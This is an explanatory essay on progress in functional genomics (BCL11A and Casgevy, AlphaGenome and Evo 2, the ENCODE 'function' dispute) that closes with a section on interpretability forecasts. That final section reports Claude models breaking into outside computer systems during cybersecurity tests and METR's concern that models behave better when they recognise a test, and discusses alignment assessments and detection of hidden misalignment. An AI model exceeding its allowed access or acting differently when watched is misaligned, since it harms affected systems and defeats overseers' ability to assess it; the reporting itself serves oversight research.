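*A QTL influencing F cell production maps to a gene* (Menzel, Garner and Gut, 2007) reported the first link to BCL11A. It needed only 179 people from a British twin registry because it selected those with very many or very few red cells containing fetal haemoglobin. Larger studies soon confirmed the link in Sardinians, African Americans and people in China and Thailand.

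In December 2008, *Human fetal hemoglobin expression is regulated by the developmental stage-specific repressor BCL11A* showed that the gene suppresses fetal haemoglobin. When researchers reduced BCL11A in the cells that develop into adult red blood cells, those cells made large amounts of fetal haemoglobin. The researchers also found the BCL11A protein attached to several places among the haemoglobin genes, and named it as a target for treatment.

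Disabling BCL11A outright was risky because the gene has other roles. A safer treatment would lower BCL11A only in developing red cells, so researchers needed to know what controls the gene there. *An erythroid enhancer of BCL11A subject to genetic variation determines fetal hemoglobin* (2013) showed that the variants from the association studies lie in a non-coding enhancer that works only in the red-cell line. One of them disrupts a site where a transcription factor attaches, which lowers BCL11A slightly and raises fetal haemoglobin.

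Two years later researchers used CRISPR to cut the human and mouse enhancers at one position after another and see which cuts had an effect. According to *BCL11A enhancer dissection by Cas9-mediated in situ saturating mutagenesis* (2015), the two enhancers have the same function but different structures, and the crucial human sequences seem to exist only in primates. Studying the mouse enhancer alone would not have located them. By 2019 researchers had shown that a cut inside a single binding site was enough to lower BCL11A and raise fetal haemoglobin (*Gene Therapy of Beta Hemoglobinopathies*, 2025).

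In late 2023 British and American regulators approved Casgevy, a treatment in which doctors remove a patient's blood stem cells, cut this enhancer with CRISPR and return the cells. Researchers still did not know exactly why the cut worked so well. An explanation came in 2025, according to St. Jude's *Gene therapy for sickle cell and beta thalassemia works*. The enhancer folds the surrounding DNA into a rosette that touches several of BCL11A's other control regions and keeps the gene active. The cut breaks up the rosette, and repressive proteins can then silence the gene.

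| Step | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| From the association to the gene's role in haemoglobin | 2007–2008 | About 1 year |
| From that role to the enhancer | 2008–2013 | 5 years |
| From the enhancer to a detailed map of it | 2013–2015 | 2 years |
| From the map to an approved therapy | 2015–2023 | 8 years |
| From the approval to an account of why the cut works | 2023–2025 | 2 years |

Researchers spent half of the 16 years between the first association and the approval finding the gene's role, locating its enhancer and mapping that enhancer in detail, and the other half developing and testing a treatment. Finding the gene's role was the quickest step, probably because they already knew which cells to test and what to measure in them. Locating the enhancer took five times as long, and researchers could not map it in detail until they had CRISPR, which was first used to edit human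 cells in 2013.

The last row of the table also matters for anyone who hopes to control a system before fully understanding it. Doctors needed to know where to cut and what would follow, but they didn't need to know about the rosette. Still, knowing more of the mechanism can make other treatments possible. *Pathogenic BCL11A variants provide insights into the mechanisms of human fetal hemoglobin* (2021) lists, among the discoveries made since the association studies, the places where BCL11A attaches to the control regions of the fetal haemoglobin genes. A second experimental therapy, reni-cel, edits those control regions rather than BCL11A. Six months after treatment, average fetal haemoglobin had risen from 2.5% to 48.1%, and 27 of 28 patients had no further severe attacks from blocked blood vessels, according to The Medicine Maker's *CRISPR therapy raises fetal hemoglobin in sickle cell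 disease* (2026).

BCL11A was about as favourable a case as geneticists could hope for. The effect was large, the trait was easy to measure, and researchers could grow the relevant cells from blood. Most association signals are less favourable. The first step for BCL11A took a year. Even if a research group needed only that long for each of the 18,537 credible sets, a hundred groups would take about 185 years to get through them.

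### What AlphaGenome and Evo 2 predict

Because of numbers like that, biologists want models that can replace some of the experiments. AlphaGenome, from Google DeepMind, takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts laboratory measurements of gene activity, how the cell edits its RNA copies, where transcription factors attach, and which pieces of DNA touch when the chromosome folds. Its training data came largely from public projects such as ENCODE. To estimate a variant's effect, researchers run the model on the sequence with and without the variant and compare the predictions. This takes less than a second on one graphics processor.

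Avsec and colleagues tested AlphaGenome on 26 kinds of variant prediction, and it matched or beat the best existing model on 25. One test used variants that geneticists had already linked to higher or lower activity of a particular gene. When set to predict the direction of the change with 90% accuracy, AlphaGenome makes a prediction for 41% of these variants, compared with 19% for Borzoi, an earlier model.

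AlphaGenome predicts the direction of a variant's effect much better than its size. Across 17,675 such effects, the correlation between its predictions and the measurements was 0.50, where 1 means a perfect ranking. When Avsec and colleagues ignored direction and compared only sizes, the correlation fell to 0.10. The model does considerably better on the variants for which it predicts the strongest effects.

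AlphaGenome also predicted a direction for at least one variant in 49% of the credible sets, at a setting that was 80% accurate on the earlier test. A stricter method that accounts for how likely each variant is to be the cause cut this to 11%. For those sets, the model offers a quick hypothesis about whether a non-coding variant raises or lowers a particular gene's activity, which is part of what geneticists spent 2008 to 2013 working out for BCL11A. Researchers still have to confirm that hypothesis in the right cells.

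Avsec and colleagues report that AlphaGenome performs poorly on enhancers more than 100,000 letters from their gene and on differences between tissues. They had not tested whether it can predict differences between individual people's genomes, a known weakness of such models. It also predicts only molecular effects, not whether a change in gene activity will make anyone ill.

Evo 2 works differently. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, trained it on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life, with no information about what any of it does. Like a language model, it learns to predict the next letter, and its larger version has 40 billion parameters. To judge a variant, researchers compare how probable the model finds the sequence with it and without it:

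score = log P(sequence with the variant) − log P(original sequence)

A strongly negative score means the variant breaks a pattern that evolution has usually preserved, which is a reason to suspect that the variant is harmful.

This works well for a model trained without medical labels. Evo 2 outperformed the other models that Brixi and colleagues tested at recognizing disease-causing variants outside genes and disease-causing insertions and deletions within them. For single-letter changes within genes, the most familiar type, its two versions came fourth and fifth, behind three specialized models. Evo 2 is useless for proteins from viruses that infect people, because Brixi and colleagues deliberately excluded those viruses from its training data. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds a laboratory test in which DNA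 that Evo 2 designed with the help of other models had the intended pattern of open and closed regions.

BCL11A is an example of what such a score leaves out. The crucial part of its enhancer seems to exist only in primates, so a model that relies on comparisons between species has less evidence there. Even if the model identified the site as important, it would correctly score the therapeutic cut as damage, but the score would not show that this damage, confined to the blood, helps people with sickle-cell disease.

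### Deep models against simple sums

AlphaGenome and Evo 2 start from a change in the DNA. Other models are built to predict how the rest of the cell responds when researchers turn a gene up or down. If they worked, biologists could skip many of the 200 million experiments on pairs of genes. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* compared seven of these models with methods simple enough to work out by hand.

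For pairs of genes, the simple method was to add up the two separate effects:

prediction for A and B together = result for A + result for B − result for untreated cells

Gene activity here is on a logarithmic scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some other gene measures 5 in untreated cells, 6 when researchers turn up A, and 7 when they turn up B. The sum predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 when they turn up both. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained seven deep models on half of the pairs and tested them on the other half. All seven had a substantially larger error than the sum, which uses no data on pairs.

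Even at finding interactions between two genes, which the sum cannot predict, none of the seven deep models did better than a method that assumed the pair would change nothing. The models rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and those predictions were usually wrong.

Some of the models are also meant to predict the effect of changing a gene that nobody has changed before. On this task, none consistently beat a simple linear model, or even the average result of all the other experiments. Data from similar experiments in another cell line did help, and a linear model that used it beat everything else. Training on millions of unperturbed cells added little. This suggests that the models were limited more by a lack of perturbation data than by their size or sophistication.

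Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, but others reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025), a Pfizer study, also found that a simple method beat the best deep models. *Systema* (2025) tested three deep models on ten datasets and found that simple averages did about as well. Deep models had seemed successful earlier partly because they were compared with weak alternatives. In 2023, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared its model with an older deep model, a method based on gene networks, and the assumption of no change, but that comparison did not include the average.

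Later work has complicated the result without overturning it. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) cites newer comparisons in which large pretrained models do better on some measures of accuracy, and concludes that "the jury is still out". But in July 2026 *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that a simple method did at least as well as deep models on a related task, predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a treatment already tested on others.

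AlphaGenome probably succeeds where perturbation models fail because its task is more local. It predicts what happens around a piece of DNA in cell types that researchers have already measured. A perturbation model has to predict how a change affects the whole cell, which depends on redundancy and interactions between genes.

### Prediction without explanation

A model can correctly predict a variant's effect without its users knowing why. Researchers can partly explain a prediction by changing each letter of the input in turn and seeing how the prediction changes. Avsec and colleagues did this with the model AlphaGenome for a mutation that causes a form of leukaemia by activating the gene TAL1. AlphaGenome correctly predicted the activation, and the test showed that its prediction depended on a new binding site for the transcription factor MYB. Laboratory work had already identified this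 site. The test also found a second site nearby that affects the prediction only when the mutation is present. Nobody knows what that site does. It could be a real part of how the leukaemia develops or a quirk of the model, and only an experiment on cells can settle which.

Brixi and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to study Evo 2's internal representations. They found features that mark the boundaries of the coding parts of genes, the binding sites of transcription factors, and stretches of bacterial DNA left behind by viruses. The features for coding boundaries also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. But they found many of these features by searching for matches to categories biologists already had, so the method is better at showing that the model has learned known biology than at explaining what biologists don't yet understand.

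Some biologists doubt that the sequence contains enough information for such models to succeed in general. DNA in a living cell constantly folds and refolds, and Wendy Bickmore told Quanta Magazine that geneticists have stopped thinking of the genome as a linear code. Even neighboring skin cells never regulate their genes in exactly the same way. According to the magazine, the developers reply that a model can learn the effects of folding and other layers of control from the data without representing them explicitly, and that they accept a black box if its predictions are accurate.

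AlphaGenome partly supports them, because it predicts from the sequence alone which pieces of DNA touch, and does so better than a specialized model. But it learned this from measurements of particular cell types, and its predictions are for those types. Bickmore expects it to be useful, but thinks the main gap is the cell types and stages of development that nobody has measured. Adrian Woolfson, co-founder of the biotechnology company Genyro, makes the stronger objection that diet, environment and the microbes in the body also affect what a mutation does, and that the genome contains none of this information. More measurements could close the gap Bickmore describes, but training on more genomes would not supply the information Woolfson says is missing.

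## Why could geneticists not agree on how much of the genome is functional?

The measurements that trained AlphaGenome record what happens at each place along the DNA, but not whether it matters to the cell or the person. Many of them came from the ENCODE consortium, which announced in September 2012 that 80% of the genome was functional. Its critics thought the share was closer to 10%. The two sides largely agreed about the data but disagreed about what "function" should mean. Judging how far functional genomics has come requires an answer, because coverage depends on how much of the genome has a function to find.

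### What ENCODE counted

In *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012), the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements (ENCODE) Project Consortium combined 1,640 datasets from experiments on 147 cell types. It defined a functional element as a discrete stretch of DNA that either encodes a product, such as a protein or an RNA molecule, or shows a "reproducible biochemical signature". A signature counted if it appeared again when researchers repeated the experiment, even if it made no difference to the cell.

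The experiments looked for several kinds of signature. Some identified the DNA that cells copy into RNA. Others mapped chemical tags on histones, the proteins around which DNA winds. An enzyme that cuts loosely packed DNA revealed open chromatin, where other proteins can reach the sequence, and antibodies picked out the places where particular proteins had attached. The share of the genome that counts as functional depends heavily on which of these signatures a biologist accepts:

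| What counts as functional | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Any ENCODE signature in any cell type | 80.4% |
| DNA copied into RNA | 62% |
| DNA with histone tags | 56.1% |
| Any signature except RNA and broad histone tags | 44.2% |
| Open chromatin or an attached transcription factor | 19.4% |
| Open chromatin alone | 15.2% |
| The exact site where a protein seems to attach | 8.5% |
| The protein-coding parts of genes | 1.2% |

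RNA and histone tags account for most of the 80%, and they are also the weakest evidence of function. Much of the RNA comes from introns, the parts of a gene that the cell cuts out of the RNA copy before making a protein. Some histone tags are typical of DNA that the cell has shut down, and more than half of the genome carries at least one of those.

The headline figure also counts a piece of DNA if it shows any signature in any cell type, so further experiments can only raise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the 1,640 datasets marked a random 0.1% of the genome. Together they would cover

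1 − 0.999¹⁶⁴⁰ ≈ 81%

although no single experiment had found much. ENCODE's real signatures are far from random, and they overlap a great deal, so this does not show that they are noise. It does show that a high total is weak evidence of function when so many experiments contribute to it.

The consortium, by contrast, concluded that its percentages must be underestimates, because it had studied only 119 DNA-binding proteins and few specialized cells. Ewan Birney, who led ENCODE's analysis, suggested that the remaining 20% might not be junk either, since the body has a few thousand cell types. Tom Gingeras, another senior member, said that "almost every nucleotide is associated with a function of some sort or another", according to National Geographic's *ENCODE: the rough guide to the human genome*. The consortium was more careful in its paper. It cited estimates that natural selection preserves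 only 3–8% of the genome, and acknowledged that some of the elements it had identified might have no effect on survival or reproduction.

### Three meanings applied to one piece of DNA

About half of the human genome consists of repeated sequences, many of them left behind by transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to new places, some much as a virus would. A hypothetical example is a virus-like element that landed in the genome of a distant ancestor. Mutations have since disabled its genes, but its start signal still works, and liver cells still copy part of it into an RNA molecule that they soon break down.

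The insertion has biochemical activity. Researchers who repeated the experiment on liver cells would find the RNA each time, so the insertion meets ENCODE's definition of a functional element.

Whether the insertion has a causal-role function depends on which capacity of the body a biologist wants to explain. If removing it would change nothing else in the cell, it plays no part in any capacity worth studying. But if its start signal also switches on a neighbouring gene, the insertion contributes to the liver's use of that gene, whether or not the extra activity does any good. It could also have a causal role in a liver tumour.

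Whether a piece of DNA has a selected-effect function depends on its history. The original element spread because it was good at copying itself, which explains its presence without any benefit to the ancestor. Its remains would have a selected-effect function only if people with an intact copy had tended to leave more descendants than people with a damaged one. Old insertions do sometimes become regulatory elements, and selection then begins to weed out mutations in them, but most insertions show no sign of this selection.

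*An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* (Graur, Zheng and Azevedo, 2015) mocks the idea that every activity is a function. By that logic, when a car hits a pedestrian, harming the pedestrian is a function of the hood, and denting the hood is a function of the pedestrian.

The selected-effect definition also has difficulties. A stretch of DNA might matter only for its length, for instance because it keeps two other elements the right distance apart. Deleting it would do harm, but changing its letters would not. Doolittle and Brunet (2017), in *On causal roles and selected effects*, allow for this when they estimate that perhaps 90% of human DNA contributes nothing to fitness "in any sequence-dependent way", and possibly nothing at all.

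### The case against 80%

The fiercest reply to ENCODE was *On the immortality of television sets*, published in early 2013 by a group led by Dan Graur, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Houston. Their central argument was that if 80% of the genome is functional but selection protects less than 10%, then at least 70% must keep working indefinitely while mutations accumulate in it. They compared this to expecting a television set, left on and unattended, to still work a million years later.

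They also accused the consortium of a logical error. Working enhancers bind transcription factors, but this does not mean that any stretch of DNA that binds one is a working enhancer. For example, the protein GATA1 has to bind to certain enhancers for red blood cells to develop properly, but it also binds to many other places where researchers can find no enhancer activity.

The subtraction works only if DNA that selection does not visibly protect has no function. *So I take it you aren't happy with ENCODE…* (2013), a post on the science blog The Finch and Pea, argued that Graur and colleagues were as wrong to equate function with conservation as ENCODE was to equate it with activity. The objection is partly fair, because selection can be too recent or too weak to detect. But ENCODE's 80% figure could be right only if selection were undetectable across most of the genome.

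W. Ford Doolittle, a biochemist at Dalhousie University in Canada, also published a critique in 2013, *Is junk DNA bunk?* His later article with Brunet relies partly on comparisons with other animals. The pufferfish genome is much smaller than the human genome, and the lungfish genome is dozens of times larger. If researchers ran ENCODE's experiments on a lungfish and found about as many functional elements as in a human, most of the lungfish genome would be junk, and there would be no reason to think that human DNA is free of it. If they found dozens of times as many, they would have to conclude either that a lungfish needs far more instructions than a person or that their definition of "functional" included the wrong things.

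Mattick and Dinger (2013) answered in *The extent of functionality in the human genome* that some large genomes arose when a species duplicated its whole set of chromosomes, and that the repeats in others might have undiscovered uses. Duplication would explain a genome's size without showing that the species needs all the copies.

### Comparing the genome with random DNA

Another objection was that ENCODE had no null control, meaning the same measurement on material with no evolved function. The Finch and Pea's *ENCODE Media FAIL* (2012) made this point in the week of the announcement, when it asked what non-functional DNA ought to look like. It would not be inert. A transcription factor typically recognizes a sequence of only 6 to 15 letters. In a random sequence the length of the human genome, a given eight-letter word would appear about

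3.05 billion ÷ 4⁸ ≈ 47,000

times on each strand. A protein that recognizes the word could attach to many of these sites, and because they stay in the same place it would do so every time anyone repeated the experiment. Reproducibility rules out errors of measurement, but chance matches in the sequence are reproducible too.

Sean Eddy, a genomics researcher who had helped plan ENCODE, called for a control made of random DNA. In *The ENCODE project* (Eddy, 2013), he criticized the consortium's publicity for misleadingly claiming that all the textbooks were wrong. He was also unhappy with one critique of ENCODE, which was so vitriolic that reporters wrote about the quarrel instead of the science.

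Michael White and colleagues ran a version of this control in 2013. They attached short pieces of DNA to a reporter gene, whose activity is easy to measure, and tested thousands of them in living mouse retinas. Some were sequences that a transcription factor binds in the genome, and others were random. As one of the researchers explained in *Finding function in the genome with a null hypothesis* (2013), another post on The Finch and Pea, different random sequences had different effects on the reporter gene, and each had the same effect when retested. Random DNA can easily look functional if the only requirement is a reproducible effect.

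White and colleagues proposed using the spread of results from random DNA as a baseline, and calling a class of sequences functional only if its results differ from that baseline. The sequences from the genome met this standard because many of them activated the gene far more strongly than random DNA did. The control therefore supports some of ENCODE's catalogue but undermines its criterion. However, it tested short sequences outside their chromosomes and in one tissue. Nobody has run all of ENCODE's experiments on a random genome, so nobody knows how much of the 80% figure would be reproduced by random DNA.

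### The consortium's reply

Members of ENCODE conceded a good deal in their response, *Defining functional DNA elements in the human genome* (Kellis, Wold and colleagues, 2014). They wrote that there is no universal definition of function and that biochemical signatures alone are not definitive proof of it, giving GATA1's idle binding sites as an example. They also accepted that some RNA is probably noise, because a cell that never copied the wrong DNA would need a great deal of proofreading. Of the DNA that produces the type of RNA whose abundance they could estimate, 70% produces less than about one molecule per cell.

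They gave two further reasons why the biochemical figure is so high. The share of the genome that an experiment marks depends on how strong a signal researchers require, and DNA with stronger signals tends to be better conserved. Experiments also have limited resolution, so one may mark several hundred letters of DNA around a protein that touches only about ten, and all of them count towards the total.

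But Kellis and colleagues did not accept evolutionary evidence as decisive. They described three kinds of evidence: biochemical signatures, conservation between species, and genetic experiments that change the DNA and look for an effect. Each can miss real functions. Mice survive the deletion of some of the most highly conserved DNA known, so a genetic experiment can find no effect even where selection has clearly acted. Conservation across mammals provides little information about elements that only primates have.

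Their best example comes from the haemoglobin genes. One of the sites where BCL11A binds to switch off fetal haemoglobin has open chromatin but shows no activity in the standard test for enhancers. The site also shows almost no conservation across mammals, partly because only primates shut down the fetal genes in adults.

This shows that an unconserved element can matter, but not that most do. Kellis and colleagues themselves found that a vast portion of the genome is "biochemically active but selectively neutral", and said it was hard to separate specific functions from noise in DNA with weak signals and little conservation. They offered no replacement for the 80% figure, and argued that the map of signatures is far more important than any interim estimate of how much of the genome is functional.

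### Estimates from evolution

The main alternative to counting signatures is to look for DNA that has changed less than expected from mutation alone. Mutations occur in functional and useless DNA alike, but selection removes many of the harmful ones. Functional DNA therefore accumulates fewer differences between species, and geneticists call it constrained.

*Identifying a High Fraction of the Human Genome to be under Selective Constraint* (2010) lined up the human genome with those of 33 other mammals and looked for places with fewer changed letters than expected. These places covered about 7% of the genome. The method's weakness is that it mostly finds elements that many mammals share.

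Rands and colleagues (2014) tried to correct for this in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*. They counted insertions and deletions instead of changed letters, and compared pairs of species that had diverged at different times. Closely related pairs shared more constrained DNA than distant pairs, which means that regulatory DNA gains and loses functions as species evolve. By extending this trend to the present, they estimated that 8.2% of the human genome is constrained today. Only about a quarter of that DNA has been under constraint in both humans and mice since their lineages separated.

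All such estimates need a baseline, a set of sequences assumed to have no function, and geneticists often use old transposable elements for this. Mattick and Dinger call this circular. If some of those elements are functional, the baseline has changed more slowly than sequence without a function would, and the estimate of constraint comes out too low. Other baselines and methods give higher figures. Kellis and colleagues cite several between 12% and 15%, and studies of human populations that add another 4% to 11% for recent selection, for a total of at most 26%.

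*A Statistical Framework to Predict Functional Non-Coding Regions in the Human Genome* (2015) gave a higher estimate by combining 22 measurements of conservation and biochemical signatures. It estimated the probability that each position is functional, and 33.3% of the genome scored above one half. That figure depends on how much weight the biochemical signatures deserve, which geneticists dispute.

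### How many children would an 80% functional genome require?

Graur tried to settle the argument by setting an upper limit on how much of the genome could be functional, regardless of what ENCODE's signatures meant. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, and some of the people who carry them die young or have no children, so others must have more children to make up the loss. Geneticists call the resulting loss of average fitness the mutational load. More functional DNA means more places where a mutation can do harm, so each couple needs more children to keep the population from shrinking.

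Graur (2017), in *An Upper Limit on the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, uses two equations:

average fitness = (1 − 2μ)ⁿ

children needed per person = 1 ÷ average fitness

Here μ is the rate of harmful mutations per functional letter per generation, and n is the number of functional letters. Fitness is relative to that of a person with no harmful mutations. One child per person, or two per couple, would keep the population steady if everyone survived and reproduced.

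Graur chose values that favour ENCODE. The lowest recent estimate of the mutation rate is 1 in 100 million per letter. The lowest plausible share of harmful mutations in functional DNA is 4%, which counts only those that cut a protein short. Multiplying the two gives μ = 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The genome has 6.114 billion letters, counting the copies from both parents, so if 80% is functional, n is about 4.89 billion. Then

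average fitness = (1 − 8 × 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³·⁹ ≈ 0.02

and each person needs about 50 children. Graur's own figure is 51, or 102 per couple, of whom 100 would have to die or fail to reproduce.

Human populations have historically needed no more than about 1.75 children per person, and Graur set the limit at 2. At that limit, the equations give a functional share of about 14%, which Graur states as 15%. The abstract on PubMed and the University of Houston's *New Limits to Functional Portion of Human Genome Reported* give 25% instead, and readers have quoted both 15% and 25%.

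The result depends heavily on the 4%. Graur also gives an experimental estimate that about 40% of mutations in protein-coding DNA are harmful. Using that value lowers the limit to 1.4%, barely more than the share of the genome that codes for protein. Graur calls a limit below 2% "clearly false" and concludes that harmful mutations must be a very small fraction of the total. It is just as reasonable to conclude that something is wrong with the model.

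Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, explained what. Graur measures everyone against a person with no harmful mutations, and no such person has ever lived. Even if only 5% of the genome were functional, the chance of being born without any would be about e⁻³²⁰ under their assumptions. Selection acts on differences between people who exist, all of whom carry many harmful mutations. The number to worry about is therefore how much fitter than average the fittest real person would have to be. For a population of a billion they estimate it as

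fitness of the fittest person ≈ e^(5√(nus))

where average fitness is 1, u is the rate of harmful mutations, and s is the fraction of fitness a person loses by inheriting the same mutation from both parents. Their n is half of Graur's, because they count matching letters from the two parents as one site and think that Graur was wrong not to.

If 80% of the genome is functional, then with their values of u = 5 × 10⁻⁹ and s = 0.01, n is 2.56 billion, nus is 0.128, and the fittest person is about 6 times as fit as the average. A person with no harmful mutations would be over 100 billion times as fit as the average. If s is 0.001, the fittest person is only about 1.8 times as fit. The formula puts the fittest person five standard deviations above the mean, which is slightly low for a population of a billion. Using six standard deviations with s = 0.01 raises the figure from 6 to 8.6, which is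 demanding but far from absurd.

The rebuttal seems right, and Graur may have thought so too. According to a post on the Peaceful Science forum, *Limits on functional fraction of human genome?*, Graur reported reviewing the paper and approving it without changes. Losing the ceiling also weakens other estimates, such as Eddy's. He had told Scientific American, in *Friction over Function*, that at least 85% to 90% of the genome must not be critical to health, and the magazine explained this partly by the number of mutations a population could survive. But the 80% figure does not become likely because a proof against it failed. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues took no position on the true share, said it may well be low, and found many of the criticisms of ENCODE well founded. The case for a figure near 10% now depends mainly on constraint.

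### Where the dispute stands

ENCODE has tightened its definition. Its 2020 paper, *Expanded encyclopaedias of DNA elements in the human and mouse genomes*, still counted biochemical activities, but only those "with mechanistic roles in gene or genome regulation". That is close to a causal-role definition, and the dead insertion in the liver would no longer qualify just by producing RNA.

Evolutionary biologists put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that DNA is functional. *Genomic indicators of gene function*, published in August 2026, treats junk as the null hypothesis and says that function "must be demonstrated, not assumed". It describes ENCODE's position and the selected-effect view as opposed, so researchers still do not share a definition of "function".

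Outside the specialist literature, the 2012 headlines have lasted better than the corrections. *Next-Generation Sequencing*, a 2016 medical review, headed its section on ENCODE "Debunking the Myth of 'Junk' DNA". *Current advances of epigenetics in periodontology from ENCODE project*, a 2021 review for specialists in gum disease, states that scientists had mischaracterized more than 80% of the genome as junk. Doolittle blames incentives, and said in a 2015 interview, *The Philosophical Approach*, that ENCODE would not have got its funding if it had declared 80% of the genome to be junk. That is a guess about motives, and the consortium was more open about neutral elements in its own paper than its spokesmen were in public.

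There is little sign that the argument slowed the research. Researchers can test particular elements without agreeing on how much of the genome is functional, and work on the BCL11A enhancer went ahead while the argument was at its height. AlphaGenome's developers could also train on ENCODE's measurements without deciding which of them reflect a function.

The definition does matter when someone uses the catalogue to judge a variant. Suppose every disease-causing variant lies in DNA the catalogue lists as functional. If the catalogue covers 80% of the genome, a harmless variant has an 80% chance of lying there too. Finding a variant there therefore makes it at most 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as likely to cause disease as before, which hardly helps a doctor. With the strictest category, which covers 8.5%, the same reasoning gives a factor of almost 12, though that category would miss some disease-causing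 variants.

The definition of function also affects how forecasts are scored, including the part of NHGRI's 2030 prediction about elements outside genes. If a reproducible signature is enough, ENCODE had arguably fulfilled that part eight years before NHGRI made the prediction. If function means a selected effect, biologists are still looking for some of the elements. Rands and colleagues found that about 70 million letters of constrained DNA, more than a quarter of their total, lay outside genes and the main kinds of regulatory element mapped at the time.

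## When do people expect to understand neural networks, and how are those forecasts faring?

Forecasts for interpretability are as hard to score as NHGRI's 2030 prediction, because few forecasters have said what would count as understanding a neural network. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set the nearest deadline. It wants to use interpretability to detect most of a model's problems by 2027. As of December 2026, it has not reached that goal and will probably miss it.

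### A goal for 2027 and a bet on the 2030s

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) the goal that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035), interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems "in even very advanced AI", which he called an "MRI for AI".

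The 2027 date is a target for Anthropic's staff, whereas the bet is what Amodei expects if the field stays on its current path. Even the early end of the bet falls about three years after the target, so it seems best to read 2027, like NHGRI's 2030 date, as meant to make people try hard.

Neither the goal nor the bet requires a complete explanation of a network, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing what every cell does. Amodei describes the eventual tool as a checkup with a high probability of finding many kinds of problems, such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power, or weaknesses that let users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Developers would scan a model, retrain it to fix what they found, and scan it again.

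By 2025, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put coverage at about 3% or less. He also accepted that a complete list of concepts and circuits would still leave a gap between theory and practical use.

The 2027 goal is hard to score because "most" implies a known total, and nobody can count the problems that haven't been found. Researchers can plant problems in a model and see how many an investigator finds, as Anthropic had done before Amodei wrote the essay, but planted problems may be easier to find than natural ones.

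"Most" is also a low standard for safety. Suppose a scan never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing wrong with a model. The chance that the model has a particular problem anyway is

remaining chance = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

where p is the chance before the scan and d is the share of such problems that the scan detects. If p is 10%, a scan that detects 60% of problems lowers the chance to about 4%. Lowering it to 0.1% takes a scan that detects about 99%. A tool could therefore meet Anthropic's goal and still be far from ruling a dangerous behaviour out.

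### How the 2027 goal stands

Anthropic has built new tools since Amodei wrote. In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces the Jacobian lens. According to the blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how much each internal activation affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. This reveals which concepts a model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it does so.

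Such a method could help an investigator notice that a model is using a concept that does not appear in its output, but it covers only part of the network's processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares language models to the brain, where a person can describe a plan to go shopping but not the circuits that adjust posture. If the comparison is right, most of a model's processing is automatic, like posture control, and a fault there might not show up among the concepts that the model is ready to output.

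METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has questioned how many problems Anthropic's tests find. In March 2026 it reviewed the company's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was. Anthropic uses this set of tests, which includes some interpretability work, to look for unwanted aims in a model. METR worried that the model might have behaved better because it recognised that it was in a test. It also pointed to minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected that there was more.

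Sensitivity is the quantity d in the formula, so METR was doubting exactly what the 2027 goal is meant to achieve. The doubts persisted with later models. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It gives four arguments: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, a review of how the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic uses the weaker term "unlikely" for the conclusion it draws from the assessment alone. A company that could reliably detect most problems by looking inside its models would not need to rely so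 heavily on the other three arguments. Anthropic also acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that misalignment which appears only in certain contexts may be harder to find than it expects.

METR's staff reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one existed. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions.

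The review assessed a whole safety argument, so it is only indirect evidence about interpretability. But if Anthropic had a tool that could find most problems, it would have had good reason to show it to the reviewers.

Real incidents have been a harder test for interpretability. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company told Congress in a letter that the cause was best understood as a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that account, according to a critic's complaints summarized in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By September Anthropic had judged the behaviour misaligned. A tool that met the 2027 goal should let researchers detect such a tendency before the test, or at least determine afterwards which explanation is correct.

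There is also no agreed way to demonstrate success. Ajeya Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to pass the benchmarks.

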